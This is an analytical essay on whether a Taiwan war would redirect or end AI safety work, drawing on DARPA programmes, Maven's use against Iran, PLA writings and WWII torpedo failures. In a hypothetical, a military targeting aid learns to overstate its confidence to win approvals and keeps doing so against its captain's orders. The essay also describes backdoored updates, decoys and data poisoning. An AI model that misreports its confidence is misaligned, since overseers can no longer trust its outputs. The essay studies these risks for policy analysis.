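# Whether war would redirect AI safety work toward reliability and security or abandon it

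## The claim and the kinds of safety work it covers

AI safety work is research, engineering and evaluation meant to stop AI systems from harming anyone. AI companies, universities, civilian government institutes and defence ministries all pay for some of it. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, would put all of these funders under pressure, and people disagree about what would happen to the work. Some expect it to shift toward making AI systems reliable and hard to attack, because both armed forces would want that. Others think the rush to field new systems would outweigh even the armed forces' interest in reliability and security, and that work with no battlefield use would stop.

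Part of the difficulty is that "safety" has more than one definition. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, follow safety engineers in calling a system safe if it does not affect its surroundings in a hazardous way, and the things worth protecting can include military assets as well as human lives. They complain that AI researchers have blurred the word into "alignment" and even "capabilities". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field written with advisers from more than 30 countries, call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction. That definition covers both an engineer who keeps a missile from locking on to its own fleet and a biologist who checks whether a chatbot would help someone make a toxin. A war could double the engineer's budget and end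 the biologist's, so a single answer about "AI safety" as a whole would not describe what happens to either.

### One targeting aid, seven kinds of work

An AI system on a US warship near Taiwan might take in radar, satellite images and radio intercepts, label each vessel in the strait, and rank the ones worth striking. An officer would then decide whether to strike. Labelling the vessels would be hard because some civilian ones might be serving the military. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, notes that China rehearses landings with civilian vehicle ferries, many of them modified for possible military use.

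Reliability is how often the aid does what its user expects under the conditions of use. If it labels 97 of 100 ships correctly on a clear day but 80 in heavy rain, an officer using it on a rainy night needs to know the figure for rain. Bengio and colleagues tie the term to the conditions that developers designed a system for. In a war the conditions of use matter more, because the enemy has every reason to move the fight into conditions the system wasn't designed for.

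Adversarial robustness is how well the aid keeps working while someone tries to mislead or corrupt it. A Chinese crew might do this without touching the software, by hanging radar reflectors on a landing ship so that it looks like a trawler. Security is the protection of the model, its data and its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) against theft, sabotage and takeover. A spy who copies the weights breaches the aid's security, and so does a programmer who hides a rule in an update so that the aid ignores one class of hull.

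The aid has operator alignment when it pursues what the person or body in command of it intends. Suppose the developers trained the aid by rewarding it for every nomination that officers approved. It might learn to overstate its confidence, because that wins approvals, and keep doing so after the captain has asked for cautious estimates. The errors would all be toward overconfidence, even though no enemy had interfered. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly distinguishes plain unreliability, compromise by an adversary, and misalignment, which can arise from ordinary training and may get worse as systems become more capable (CNAS 2026). CNAS adds that many of the same detection and mitigation tools work against both compromise and misalignment. If that is right, a navy that pays to find tampering also gets some of what it needs to find misalignment, which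 supports the case for redirection.

Wider alignment is a system's respect for law, ethics and other people's interests, even against its operator's wishes. An aid with this property would refuse the captain's order to put a ferry full of passengers at the top of the list. Here operator alignment and wider alignment conflict, and using the word "alignment" for both hides the conflict. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their glossary, where the intentions a system is aligned with may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

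A misuse evaluation tests whether a model helps people do harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the aid runs on a general-purpose language model, testers would want to know whether the same model would help an amateur break into a port's control system. A societal-harm evaluation tests for effects on people outside the user's control, such as discrimination, surveillance or civilian deaths. For the aid, investigators might count the fishermen who died in strikes it had recommended and compare that number with the deaths caused by a fleet working without it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, is roughly this sort of work. It looked at early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm.

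Some methods serve several of these purposes. Assurance is the evidence, mostly from testing, that a system is reliable or secure enough to use. Much of it comes from operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions before the military fields it widely. For the aid, that means a regular crew using it at night while someone jams the radar. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings or its record of actions. It might expose the hidden rule about hulls or the habit of overstating confidence.

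A navy that owns an AI aid benefits directly from work on reliability, adversarial robustness, security and operator alignment. Broader alignment work and evaluations of societal harm mostly protect people other than the customer. Misuse evaluation falls between these two groups, because a government at war also has reasons to fear an amateur with a cyberweapon.

### The argument for redirection

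Online debate among AI safety researchers contains pieces of the case, usually as the remark that a military cannot deploy a system with hidden objectives and so has both the motive and the money to prevent them. Written out in full, it takes five premises, the last of which is really the conclusion:

1. Militaries value AI systems that behave predictably and that an enemy cannot easily hijack.
2. At war, they pay for what they value.
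3. What they pay for is real safety work, and not just a label on something else.
4. Work with no battlefield use loses its support.
5. The sum of these changes is redirection, not abandonment.

Safety work is redirected when its people and money move to another safety problem, and abandoned when it stops and they move to capabilities work or are not reassigned.

The first premise has some support in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which describes militaries as often conservative about new capabilities and makes adoption depend on how much confidence states have in them. But the AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* describes the development and even deployment of military AI as "unfettered", and sees no evidence that the systems comply with even rudimentary principles of safety engineering. A buyer can want a reliable weapon, and be confident of getting one,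 yet accept it without proof that it is reliable, so the second premise doesn't follow from the first.

Khlaaf and West question the third. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and loosened them until they no longer guarantee much. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses. If they are right, a wartime budget could include a lot of spending labelled as safety that buys very little safety.

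Testimony from Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, supports the fourth premise. "Militaries rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools", he told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, "so they don't get them." He was speaking of militaries in general, and war did not create the weak demand he describes. His remark also leaves open whether somebody other than the military would keep paying.

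The fifth premise does not follow from the first four. Suppose a defence contractor in Virginia hires a test engineer in the same month that an institute in London lays off a biosecurity evaluator. Safety work has grown in Virginia and shrunk in London, but none has moved from one to the other. The total amount of safety work could also fall a long way while the first four premises stayed true.

### The argument for abandonment

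*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* briefly states the opposing view. It argues that most AI forecasts treat a war over Taiwan as a war about AI, but that the war might well start for older reasons, before leaders on either side take artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) seriously. At the time of writing, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030; the author thought the 2027 figure was a bit high.

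If leaders recognise the importance of such AI during the fighting and begin to treat it as a matter of national security, the author expects attacks on chip plants and data centres, secret crash programmes, assassinations, and "little room for safety research, let alone any sort of coordination on AI". This prediction takes up one sentence about one branch of the scenario, and the author calls these thoughts mostly speculation and asks for proper modelling. The author does not say which kinds of safety research would have little room. The prediction may not cover checking whether the enemy has tampered with a model, since an officer might not call that research.

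Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an AI race with China already serves to justify lower thresholds for safety and security, so that systems reach the field faster. They think this also harms the United States, because adversaries can exploit insecure models. They therefore agree with the redirection view that reliable, secure systems are in the military's interest, but they doubt that the people in charge will act on that interest.

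Their own history includes evidence that a race with a rival power does not always drive standards down. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed formal risk analysis in the middle of the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people for the risk from nuclear power. Still, Starr's bound applied to power stations, and people had decades to argue about it during the Cold War, much longer than a shooting war would allow.

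### How long the war lasts, and who pays

In a war that lasts weeks, both sides fight with the AI they already have. A research project that starts on the first day delivers nothing before the ceasefire, so the relevant questions are whether commanders skip tests, switch off safeguards or widen a system's permissions. Safety research elsewhere might pause and then resume with the same people. A war that lasts years affects budgets and careers. Reports of failures in combat have time to reach the engineers, and whole programmes can close.

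War would also affect the supply of chips. The LessWrong essay cites an estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company on whose chips both countries depend. During a shortage that long, safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else for computing power, and any prediction of how they would fare is a guess.

The answer also depends on who pays for the work. Defence ministries buy systems for their own use, so the redirection argument fits them best. Civilian government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have no forces to equip, and a government at war could leave them alone, give them a military task or close them. AI companies pay for a large share of safety work themselves, for their own reasons. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describe most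 risk management of this kind as voluntary. A company can drop a voluntary commitment without anyone's permission. It can also keep one that military officials dislike, if it accepts the consequences.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has already faced some of those consequences. In early 2026 it refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google reached agreements to supply classified networks. Anthropic went to court over the label. The dispute bears on the fourth premise because it was about limits on use, and nobody involved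 was arguing against reliability or security.

### What evidence there is

The United States and China have not fought a war over Taiwan, so all the evidence is indirect. Earlier wars show how armed forces in a hurry handled testing and faulty weapons, but none of those weapons could learn or pursue an objective of its own.

The closest recent case is the US and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days and reports that an AI-enabled system helped pick targets and weapons. A ceasefire began on 8 April and was renewed several times before it collapsed on 8 July. O'Connor reports that Iran was still striking at US forces in the region in late November.

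That system is the Maven Smart System. Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage by computer vision. Google left it in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes how the current version works. The software combines satellite, drone, radar and other intelligence on a single map, with 179 separate data sources at US Central Command in 2024. Vision models draw a box around each possible target. An officer selects one, uses time, distance and fuel to compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Claude served as the language model, which lets officers ask questions in plain English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Anews' *US used AI-powered system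 to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying Washington Post reporting, adds that before the war Maven and Claude together generated hundreds of possible targets, with coordinates, ranked by importance.

Most of the public numbers on Maven measure speed. CSIS credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, consistent with the White House total of 13,000 over 38 days, or about 340 a day. None of these figures is an error rate. The first day of the war included a strike on a girls' school in Minab, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed.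 *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that militaries risk trading human consideration for speed as such tools become normal.

On 9 March, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memo that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme and that its oversight move to the Pentagon's AI office within 30 days. The Pentagon also requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in its fiscal year 2027 budget. The timing does not prove that the war caused either decision. As CSIS reports them, neither the memo nor the budget request separates spending on assurance from spending on new functions.

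Iran is also a poor stand-in for China. It does not compete with the United States at the frontier of AI, and the war did not cut American companies off from their chips. So the war can provide evidence about whether a military in a hurry keeps its AI reliable, but it provides little evidence about the scenario that worries the LessWrong author, in which two AI powers come to see the technology itself as the prize.

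Peacetime policies written for a wartime footing, such as the "AI-first" strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026, are made with China in mind. They show which safeguards officials are willing to give up for speed in peacetime. After a system failed them in combat, officials might give up more safeguards or fewer.

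## Why militaries want reliable AI

The first premise, that militaries value predictable AI, assumes only that they act in their own interest. If the targeting aid from the last section mistakes a decoy for a landing ship, the crew wastes a missile and gives away its position. If it mistakes a friendly frigate for a hostile one, the crew may kill people on its own side. If it reports an attack that isn't happening, the captain may fire first and widen a conflict that both governments were trying to contain.

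Failures can also lead a military to stop using a tool. An officer who knows that an AI tool is wrong one time in ten, but can't tell when, may switch it off. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* gives a similar reason for a Pentagon research programme: machine learning is hard to explain and verify, which slows its adoption in critical military uses. If this is right, even a general who cares only about speed has a reason to pay for reliability.

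### AI Forge

The US government has applied this reasoning in a research programme called AI Forge. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, runs it with two civilian bodies, the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme began as one line in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead work on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. In January 2026, eight companies that build the most advanced AI models attended a workshop with the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), an announcement dated 1 June, presented the 15 research challenges that resulted. University teams would work on these with access to the companies' models and computing power. DARPA plans to revisit the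 list every six months.

The awards run from $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects of up to a year. It would take more than 750 awards of $3 million to match the $2.3 billion that the Pentagon requested for Maven and its companion system, though research usually costs less than fielding software across a whole force. The Action Plan and the workshop both came before the war with Iran, so AI Forge is evidence of what officials wanted before the fighting started, not of what they would protect during a war.

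DARPA wants interpretability research that operators can act on. According to the programme's research guide, DARPA's *AI Forge*, many current methods only find correlations. They show that some feature mattered to a decision but not what caused it. One challenge is therefore to develop causal methods. A researcher studying the targeting aid might notice that an internal signal rises whenever the aid labels a ship as hostile. To test whether the signal causes the label, she could suppress the signal and see whether the label changes. She would then have to repeat the test with radar images taken under jamming, because the aid might produce the same label through a different internal process when its inputs get worse.

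Another interpretability challenge concerns failures that build up over many steps. An AI aid might misread one ship on Monday, store the error in its memory, use it to interpret three days of reports and recommend a bad strike on Thursday. DARPA asks for tools that can trace such a failure to its cause without access to the model's internal workings. A military that rents a model from a company may not have that access.

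The challenges in adversarial robustness range from corrupted training data to groups of AI agents in which the enemy controls one member. One challenge is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from live data after the military fields it. DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. But an enemy can feed misleading data to a system that learns in the field. If Chinese crews sailed the same decoys through the strait every day for a month, the aid might gradually change how it identifies landing ships. The guide acknowledges that continual learning creates "profound security vulnerabilities" but says its operational benefits outweigh the risks. Researchers may work on making it safer, but the guide treats the decision to use it as already made.

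The third area, AI control, covers ways to make a system carry out human intent reliably: stating its goals, preventing behaviour nobody asked for, correcting it quickly and keeping human oversight effective as systems become more capable. DARPA lists badly specified goals and learned goals that differ from the operator's among the causes of failure. So a defence agency is asking for work on operator alignment, which it calls AI control, for reasons that many civilian safety researchers would recognise. Two of the five control challenges also require that safeguards not degrade the mission, which might rule out a safeguard that works but slows the crew down.

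None of the 15 challenges has discrimination or civilian deaths as its subject.

### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that private industry leaves these problems underfunded and under-explored because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. If DARPA is right, military money pays for research that otherwise wouldn't happen, but if companies already do the research, the money might mostly move researchers from one employer to another.

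The guide gives no spending figures to support the claim, and an agency launching a programme has an interest in the gap being real. Parts of the claim are still plausible. Few companies have to worry about an enemy navy jamming their sensors, or need an AI agent that can handle several levels of classified information without leaks between them. Other parts look weaker. A bank that lets an AI agent move money also needs to know why the agent went wrong after 200 steps, and any company with a public chatbot has users who try to trick it. The eight companies at the workshop also helped agree on the list, which suggests they have at least some interest. DARPA uses softer wording in places, describing the advances as "not always immediately commercializable".

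A second DARPA programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), gives more reason to doubt the claim of neglect. DARPA's *CLARA* names medicine, finance and law as possible uses alongside command and control. In a briefing of the same name, the programme's manager illustrates the technique with a pilot that checked compliance with a Federal Reserve banking regulation (Grosof, 2026). He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process of the time and produced about a hundredth as many false alarms. Banks would presumably pay for those improvements. The claim of neglect is stronger for problems that only a hostile state creates than for reliability in general.

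### CLARA and the school bus

DARPA's CLARA program tries to combine two kinds of AI. Machine learning systems learn from examples and can handle almost anything, but they make errors that are hard to predict or explain. Automated reasoning systems apply explicit rules and can prove each conclusion, but they only work in narrow fields where people have written the rules. DARPA complains that companies usually add some reasoning to a finished language model, which gives only weak assurance that the system is reliable. CLARA's researchers are supposed to build the rules in from the start.

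Grosof's example is a rule against striking a target that is too close to a school bus. A vision model might report that an object is probably a school bus, a second component would supply its distance from the target, and the rule would block the recommendation to strike. The officer would get the answer and a proof listing the facts and rules behind it, and could correct a faulty rule directly. Grosof defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability, which is narrower than evidence from testing. A proof also depends on its inputs, so if the vision model mistakes the bus for a lorry, the system can produce a valid proof that the rule does not apply.

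The programme requires more than proofs. Teams must make every answer verifiable without a higher error rate than the best existing systems, and the combined system must be more reliable than one built in the usual way, including on unusual cases. They also have to keep the computation manageable. A system needs 2^600 probabilities, a number with more than 180 digits, to describe every possible combination of 600 yes-or-no facts. If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of 10, it needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. This saving depends on the groups being independent. An enemy who fakes a ship's radar signature and its radio traffic together links two groups of facts, and a system that treats them as independent evidence will give its answer too high a probability.

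The schedule limits what CLARA could do for a war in the near future. DARPA (2026) targeted 16 June for making awards and 22 June for starting work. Grosof's plan has a 15-month first phase and a nine-month second phase, so the programme would end in mid-2028. Because it is classed as basic research, its software would still need further development before a warship could use it.

### What Chinese military writers say

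If the United States alone cared about reliability, a war could still push both sides toward speed, because each would fear a less careful rival. Chinese writers also appear to care about reliability. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Twenty of the 59 came from authors affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and 16 from people in the defence industry.

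Chinese experts' worries about military AI closely match those behind the American case for reliability. They warn that untrustworthy systems could hit civilians or friendly forces, and that poor reliability could raise the chance of war between great powers. They expect soldiers who distrust a system to use it badly or not use it at all. Some also fear that people will rely on a system too much. Bresnick presents these worries as a correction to some American accounts of Chinese thinking about military AI.

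The authors also acknowledge problems with training data and testing. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its engineers train systems on data from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of combat. Some naval data exists only on paper. Several authors complain that China has too few standards for testing intelligent weapons, and others point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Although the authors want reliable systems, few propose waiting for them, and most still want China to build these weapons because they see AI as the PLA's best chance of overtaking the United States.

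A later survey found similar concerns about enemy action and fewer about loss of control. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Concerns in the articles include hidden backdoors, fake signals and videos that fool an AI system, and hallucinations (confident statements that are false). Some writers fear errors so unlike human ones that officers will not think to look for them. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute have built a framework for rating the vulnerability of its AI systems. The survey found little about AI acting outside human control or about escalation.

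The two studies searched for different things, so comparing them does not show that the PLA has stopped worrying about escalation. Bresnick looked for articles that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and a search for those terms will find authors who discuss escalation. Wang and colleagues worked from 16 journals and newspapers with links to the PLA and found that many of the articles dealt with faster targeting.

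Neither set of articles shows what the PLA buys or what it would accept in a war. Bresnick warns that censorship and self-censorship may shape the articles, and that even people inside the PLA may not know about its latest systems. There is also a political reason to doubt that the PLA would hold out for reliable AI: a leader who distrusts his generals may accept a flawed machine because he compares it with them. President Xi Jinping has removed five of the six officers he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and an essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, attributes both the purges and the turn to AI to his distrust of his commanders. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force says that political pressure distorts the data on which Chinese military AI depends, although Chinese military publications insist that human commanders must make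 the final decisions.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that often failed. It ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, often fired too early. Its contact exploder, meant to fire when the torpedo struck a hull, tended to fail on a square hit because the impact bent the mechanism. These defects hid one another, so crews got more premature explosions when they corrected the depth and more duds when they switched off the magnetic exploder.

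All three faults could have been found in peacetime. According to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance declared the torpedo a success after two live shots, one of which failed. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and money was short. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) adds that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at an actual target before the war. It used exercise torpedoes with a camera in place of the magnetic sensor and counted a pass beneath the target as a success, so a torpedo that ran too deep passed the test. Torpedoes were also scarce, so at the outbreak of war the Navy told captains to save them by relying only on the magnetic exploder, which was supposed to sink a ship with a single shot but was the torpedo's least tested part.

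In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships. Experts sent to Pearl Harbor by the bureau blamed the crews. Defense Media Network, a military news site, counts 1,442 torpedoes fired and 211 ships reported sunk in 1942. Post-war analysis of Japanese records cut the number of ships sunk to 109, or one for about every 13 torpedoes fired.

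The repair began on 20 June 1942, when Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired into a fishing net off Western Australia, which showed how deep they ran. He did this without the bureau's specific approval, and the Naval Submarine League calls it a career-risking act. The bureau admitted the depth fault in August. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic exploders switched off in June 1943. That summer, Lockwood's men fired torpedoes into a Hawaiian cliff to find the fault in the contact exploder. Matthews counts 21 months from Pearl Harbor to the last of the three fixes.

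Meanwhile the captains had lost trust in the weapon, which is consistent with the first premise. Some disabled their magnetic exploders against orders. They also fired more torpedoes at each ship and exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to justify it. Their workaround may have saved some attacks, but it also put false data into the records the bureau might have used to find out what was wrong. Engineers who maintain an AI system could face the same problem if officers quietly override it and report that all went well.

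Distrust of a weapon can continue after its defects are fixed. The Navy's aircraft carried a related torpedo with its own defects. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, Japanese fighters and guns destroyed nearly all the American torpedo bombers before they scored a hit, and the Navy afterwards gave its carriers fewer of these planes. Engineers had greatly improved the air-launched torpedo by mid-1944, but the carriers still had fewer aircraft to drop it. Cox thinks this helps explain the disappointing number of ships sunk in the Philippine Sea that June.

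Some torpedoes also killed the people who fired them. On 25 October 1944 the submarine *Tang* fired a newer model, the Mark 18, which ran in a circle and sank her. A circling torpedo had sunk the *Tullibee* that March.

### Whether war paid for the repairs

The war gave the Navy reasons to repair the torpedo, but the repair didn't need much money. By the time of Lockwood's net test, the fleet had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, worth about $8 million at the price Matthews gives. The tests that found the faults needed a net, a cliff, a few more torpedoes and some dummy warheads dropped from a height. The submariners had lacked somebody with the authority to test the weapon and the willingness to believe them. In early 1944, more than two years into the war, the head of the bureau admitted that much of the work could and should have happened in peacetime, even on small budgets. He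 made it a permanent rule that no torpedo device enter service until the Navy had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

Japan's navy had done its testing earlier. It expected to be outnumbered by the American fleet, and between the early 1920s and 1935 it developed a long-range torpedo, the Type 93, which it tested with live warheads against real ships. The torpedo was reliable from the start of the war, so expecting a war can lead a military to make its weapons reliable, just as fighting one can. But a reliable weapon can still endanger its user, and the Type 93 did because it ran on compressed oxygen. At Midway, the cruiser *Mogami* threw its torpedoes overboard and survived heavy bombing, while the *Mikuma* kept its torpedoes and suffered fatal damage when they exploded.

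Captains in both navies could tell that a torpedo had failed when they heard it hit a hull without exploding. The buyers of an AI targeting aid may not get such clear evidence. If the system picks the wrong building and the missile hits that building, the crew sees a successful strike. Until somebody investigates and finds the error, the crew has no failure to report. Self-interest therefore gives a military a strong reason to fix failures that lose it battles, but a weaker one to look for failures it can't see.

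Military electronics took longer to fix than the Mark 14 torpedo. Radios, radars and other equipment full of vacuum tubes broke down often in the Second World War and again in Korea. These failures helped prompt the Defense Department and the electronics industry to set up the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment in 1952. The group's main report recommended that the military state in numbers how reliable its equipment had to be and require tests to prove it, but it came out in 1957, four years after the Korean armistice. Lockwood could find a bad exploder by firing it at a cliff, but nobody could do the same for thousands of kinds of electronic parts. An AI model with billions of learned numbers is probably more like the electronics than the torpedo.

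## Whether a military at war pays for testing

The redirection argument depends on the assumption that militaries at war pay for what they value. The main drawback of assurance in a war is delay, because troops who might have used a system fight without it during testing. Whether a military accepts the delay depends on how the months it would lose compare with the failures it would avoid.

### When waiting pays

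Suppose the targeting aid is right 80% of the time today, and six months of testing and repair would raise that to 95%. Suppose too that crews would use it at a steady rate for the rest of the war, which lasts T months from now. If a perfect aid would produce one unit of success a month, fielding this one today produces 0.80T. Waiting produces 0.95(T − 6), because the crews have no aid for the first six months. The two choices come out equal when

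0.95(T − 6) = 0.80T

which gives T = 38. A commander who counts only successes should wait only if he expects more than three years of war.

This sum treats a failure as a missed chance, and many failures are worse than that. A missile that hits a friendly frigate costs far more than a missile that hits nothing. Suppose each failure costs the user as much as three successes gain. The untested aid is then worth 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.20 a month, and the tested one 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80. The break-even equation becomes

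0.80(T − 6) = 0.20T

and waiting pays in any war longer than eight months. The same method gives the break-even point for other costs:

| Cost of one failure, in successes | Monthly value, untested | Monthly value, tested | Waiting pays if the war lasts longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 38 months |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 18 months |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 11.3 months |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 8 months |
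| 4 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 6 months |

If one failure does as much harm as four successes do good, the untested aid has no net value, and waiting for testing is better in any war that lasts longer than the test. If a failure does more harm than that, the crew would be better off without the untested aid even if the war ended before testing finished.

So testing has the best chance of surviving where failures hurt the user and the war is long. But the length of a war is hard to judge in advance, and nobody deciding in February whether to test could have known how long the war with Iran would last. Its first phase lasted less than six weeks, too short for a six-month test to produce anything, but there was still fighting about nine months after the war began. Nine months is long enough to justify waiting for the test if each failure cancels out three successes, but far too short if failures cancel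 out none.

The length of the test matters as much as the length of the war, because a shorter test breaks even proportionally sooner. If one month of testing produced the same improvement, it would break even after 6.3 months instead of 38, or after about six weeks instead of eight months. A navy in a hurry can therefore have good reason to fire a few torpedoes into a net even when a half-year trial would not be worth the delay.

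Some months of a war also matter more than others. A landing on Taiwan, for example, might succeed or fail in the first weeks. If each of the first six months counts double, the 38-month figure rises to 70, but the eight-month figure rises only to 10. Urgency is therefore a strong argument for skipping tests when failures are only missed chances, but a much weaker one when they do damage.

This calculation depends on numbers that a commander doesn't have until someone tests the aid. If the aid were right 60% of the time instead of 80%, and each failure cancelled out three successes, switching it on would lose the crew the equivalent of 0.60 successes a month. The commander also decides which losses to count. If the aid nominates a fishing boat and the strike kills the fishermen aboard, his own side may lose only a missile. If he counts only that loss, he could do the calculation correctly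 and still skip every test that would have protected the fishermen.

### Testing while fielding

A military can field the aid now and keep testing it in use, rather than wait for tests or skip them. Suppose reliability rises at a constant rate from 80% to 95% over six months, averaging 87.5%. If each failure cancels out three successes, the aid is worth 0.875 − 3 × 0.125 = 0.50 a month, or 3.0 over the six months, while a crew that waits gets nothing. After that, both crews have the same aid. On these assumptions, fielding early with continued testing beats waiting in a war of any length if a failure cancels out no more than four successes. If the war lasts at least six months, fielding early is better as long as a failure cancels out fewer than seven.

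Crews in combat often won't find faults as quickly as testers would, although the argument depends on their doing so. Testers know what each object is because they put it there, whereas in the field somebody has to find out afterwards what each target was. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first phase of the Iran war. At that pace, an error that occurs once in a thousand targets would occur roughly every three days, so there would be plenty of failures to learn from, but investigators would be scarce.

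A Chinese commander who has found a way to fool the aid might save it for the day of the landing. The American crew could then see several months of good results and learn nothing about the failure that mattered most. Testers can play the enemy and try the trick first. They can also stage failures too dangerous for a navy to learn about by experience, such as a false report of an incoming attack.

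Field testing also depends on honest reporting, which can break down quickly, as it did with the submarine captains of 1942. One partial remedy would be for a navy to run the aid alongside its existing methods for a few weeks, with nobody acting on the aid's advice, and compare the two. This would take up officers' time but leave them no worse armed during the trial. It still wouldn't show how officers behave once they start to trust the aid.

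### "Speed wins"

The Pentagon's current policy leans heavily toward fielding AI first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set it out in a 9 January memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". The department is to measure success by "continuous field experimentation", which means giving operators AI tools, collecting their feedback within days and updating the tools faster than an enemy can adapt.

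For seven leading projects, he orders the department's AI office to report monthly on how quickly it deploys systems and how quickly operations cycle. The office must also track usage and "mission impact" for AI systems generally, and these figures will mainly decide which systems keep their funding. An error rate could count toward mission impact if the office defined it that way. But a targeting aid that officers used constantly, and that doubled the pace of strikes, could score well on all these measures even if it picked the wrong buildings.

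Some of the seven projects could still support testing. One is to build better simulations, and another pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with and against AI. The seven also include a network of AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Each project must give its users a first demonstration within six months, the length of the whole test in the example above.

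In the memo's most quoted sentence, Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. If he means operator alignment, the sentence weakens the redirection argument, because a military should refuse to buy an aid that ignores its captain's intentions. If he means wider alignment, the sentence does not weaken the argument, which already implies that such work will lose support.

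He may instead be telling offices to stop waiting until everyone agrees, which would have nothing to do with how AI models behave. Elsewhere in the memo he uses the word for agreement between policies: his order is "aligned with" the administration's AI Action Plan, and he tells the AI office to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. The sentence appears in a paragraph about learning speed and cycle times, which fits the bureaucratic reading about as well as the technical one. It is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon has given up on AI alignment.

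Hegseth wants contracts that allow the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a "primary procurement criterion". A six-month test would miss that deadline and might not even finish before the vendor replaces the model. If a company releases a new version every four months, the testers would report on a model that the crews had already stopped using.

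There is a reasonable case for the deadline. Hegseth writes that the models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If the next version is right 95% of the time on release, a navy that spent six months repairing the old one will have wasted that time. But a vendor's 95% figure would probably come from ordinary customers' tasks, and a warship crew needs to know the model's accuracy on radar images under jamming. The department could partly fill this gap by keeping a fixed set of such images and testing every new model on it, which might take hours. This would let the department compare models, but the test couldn't replace a trial with a tired crew.

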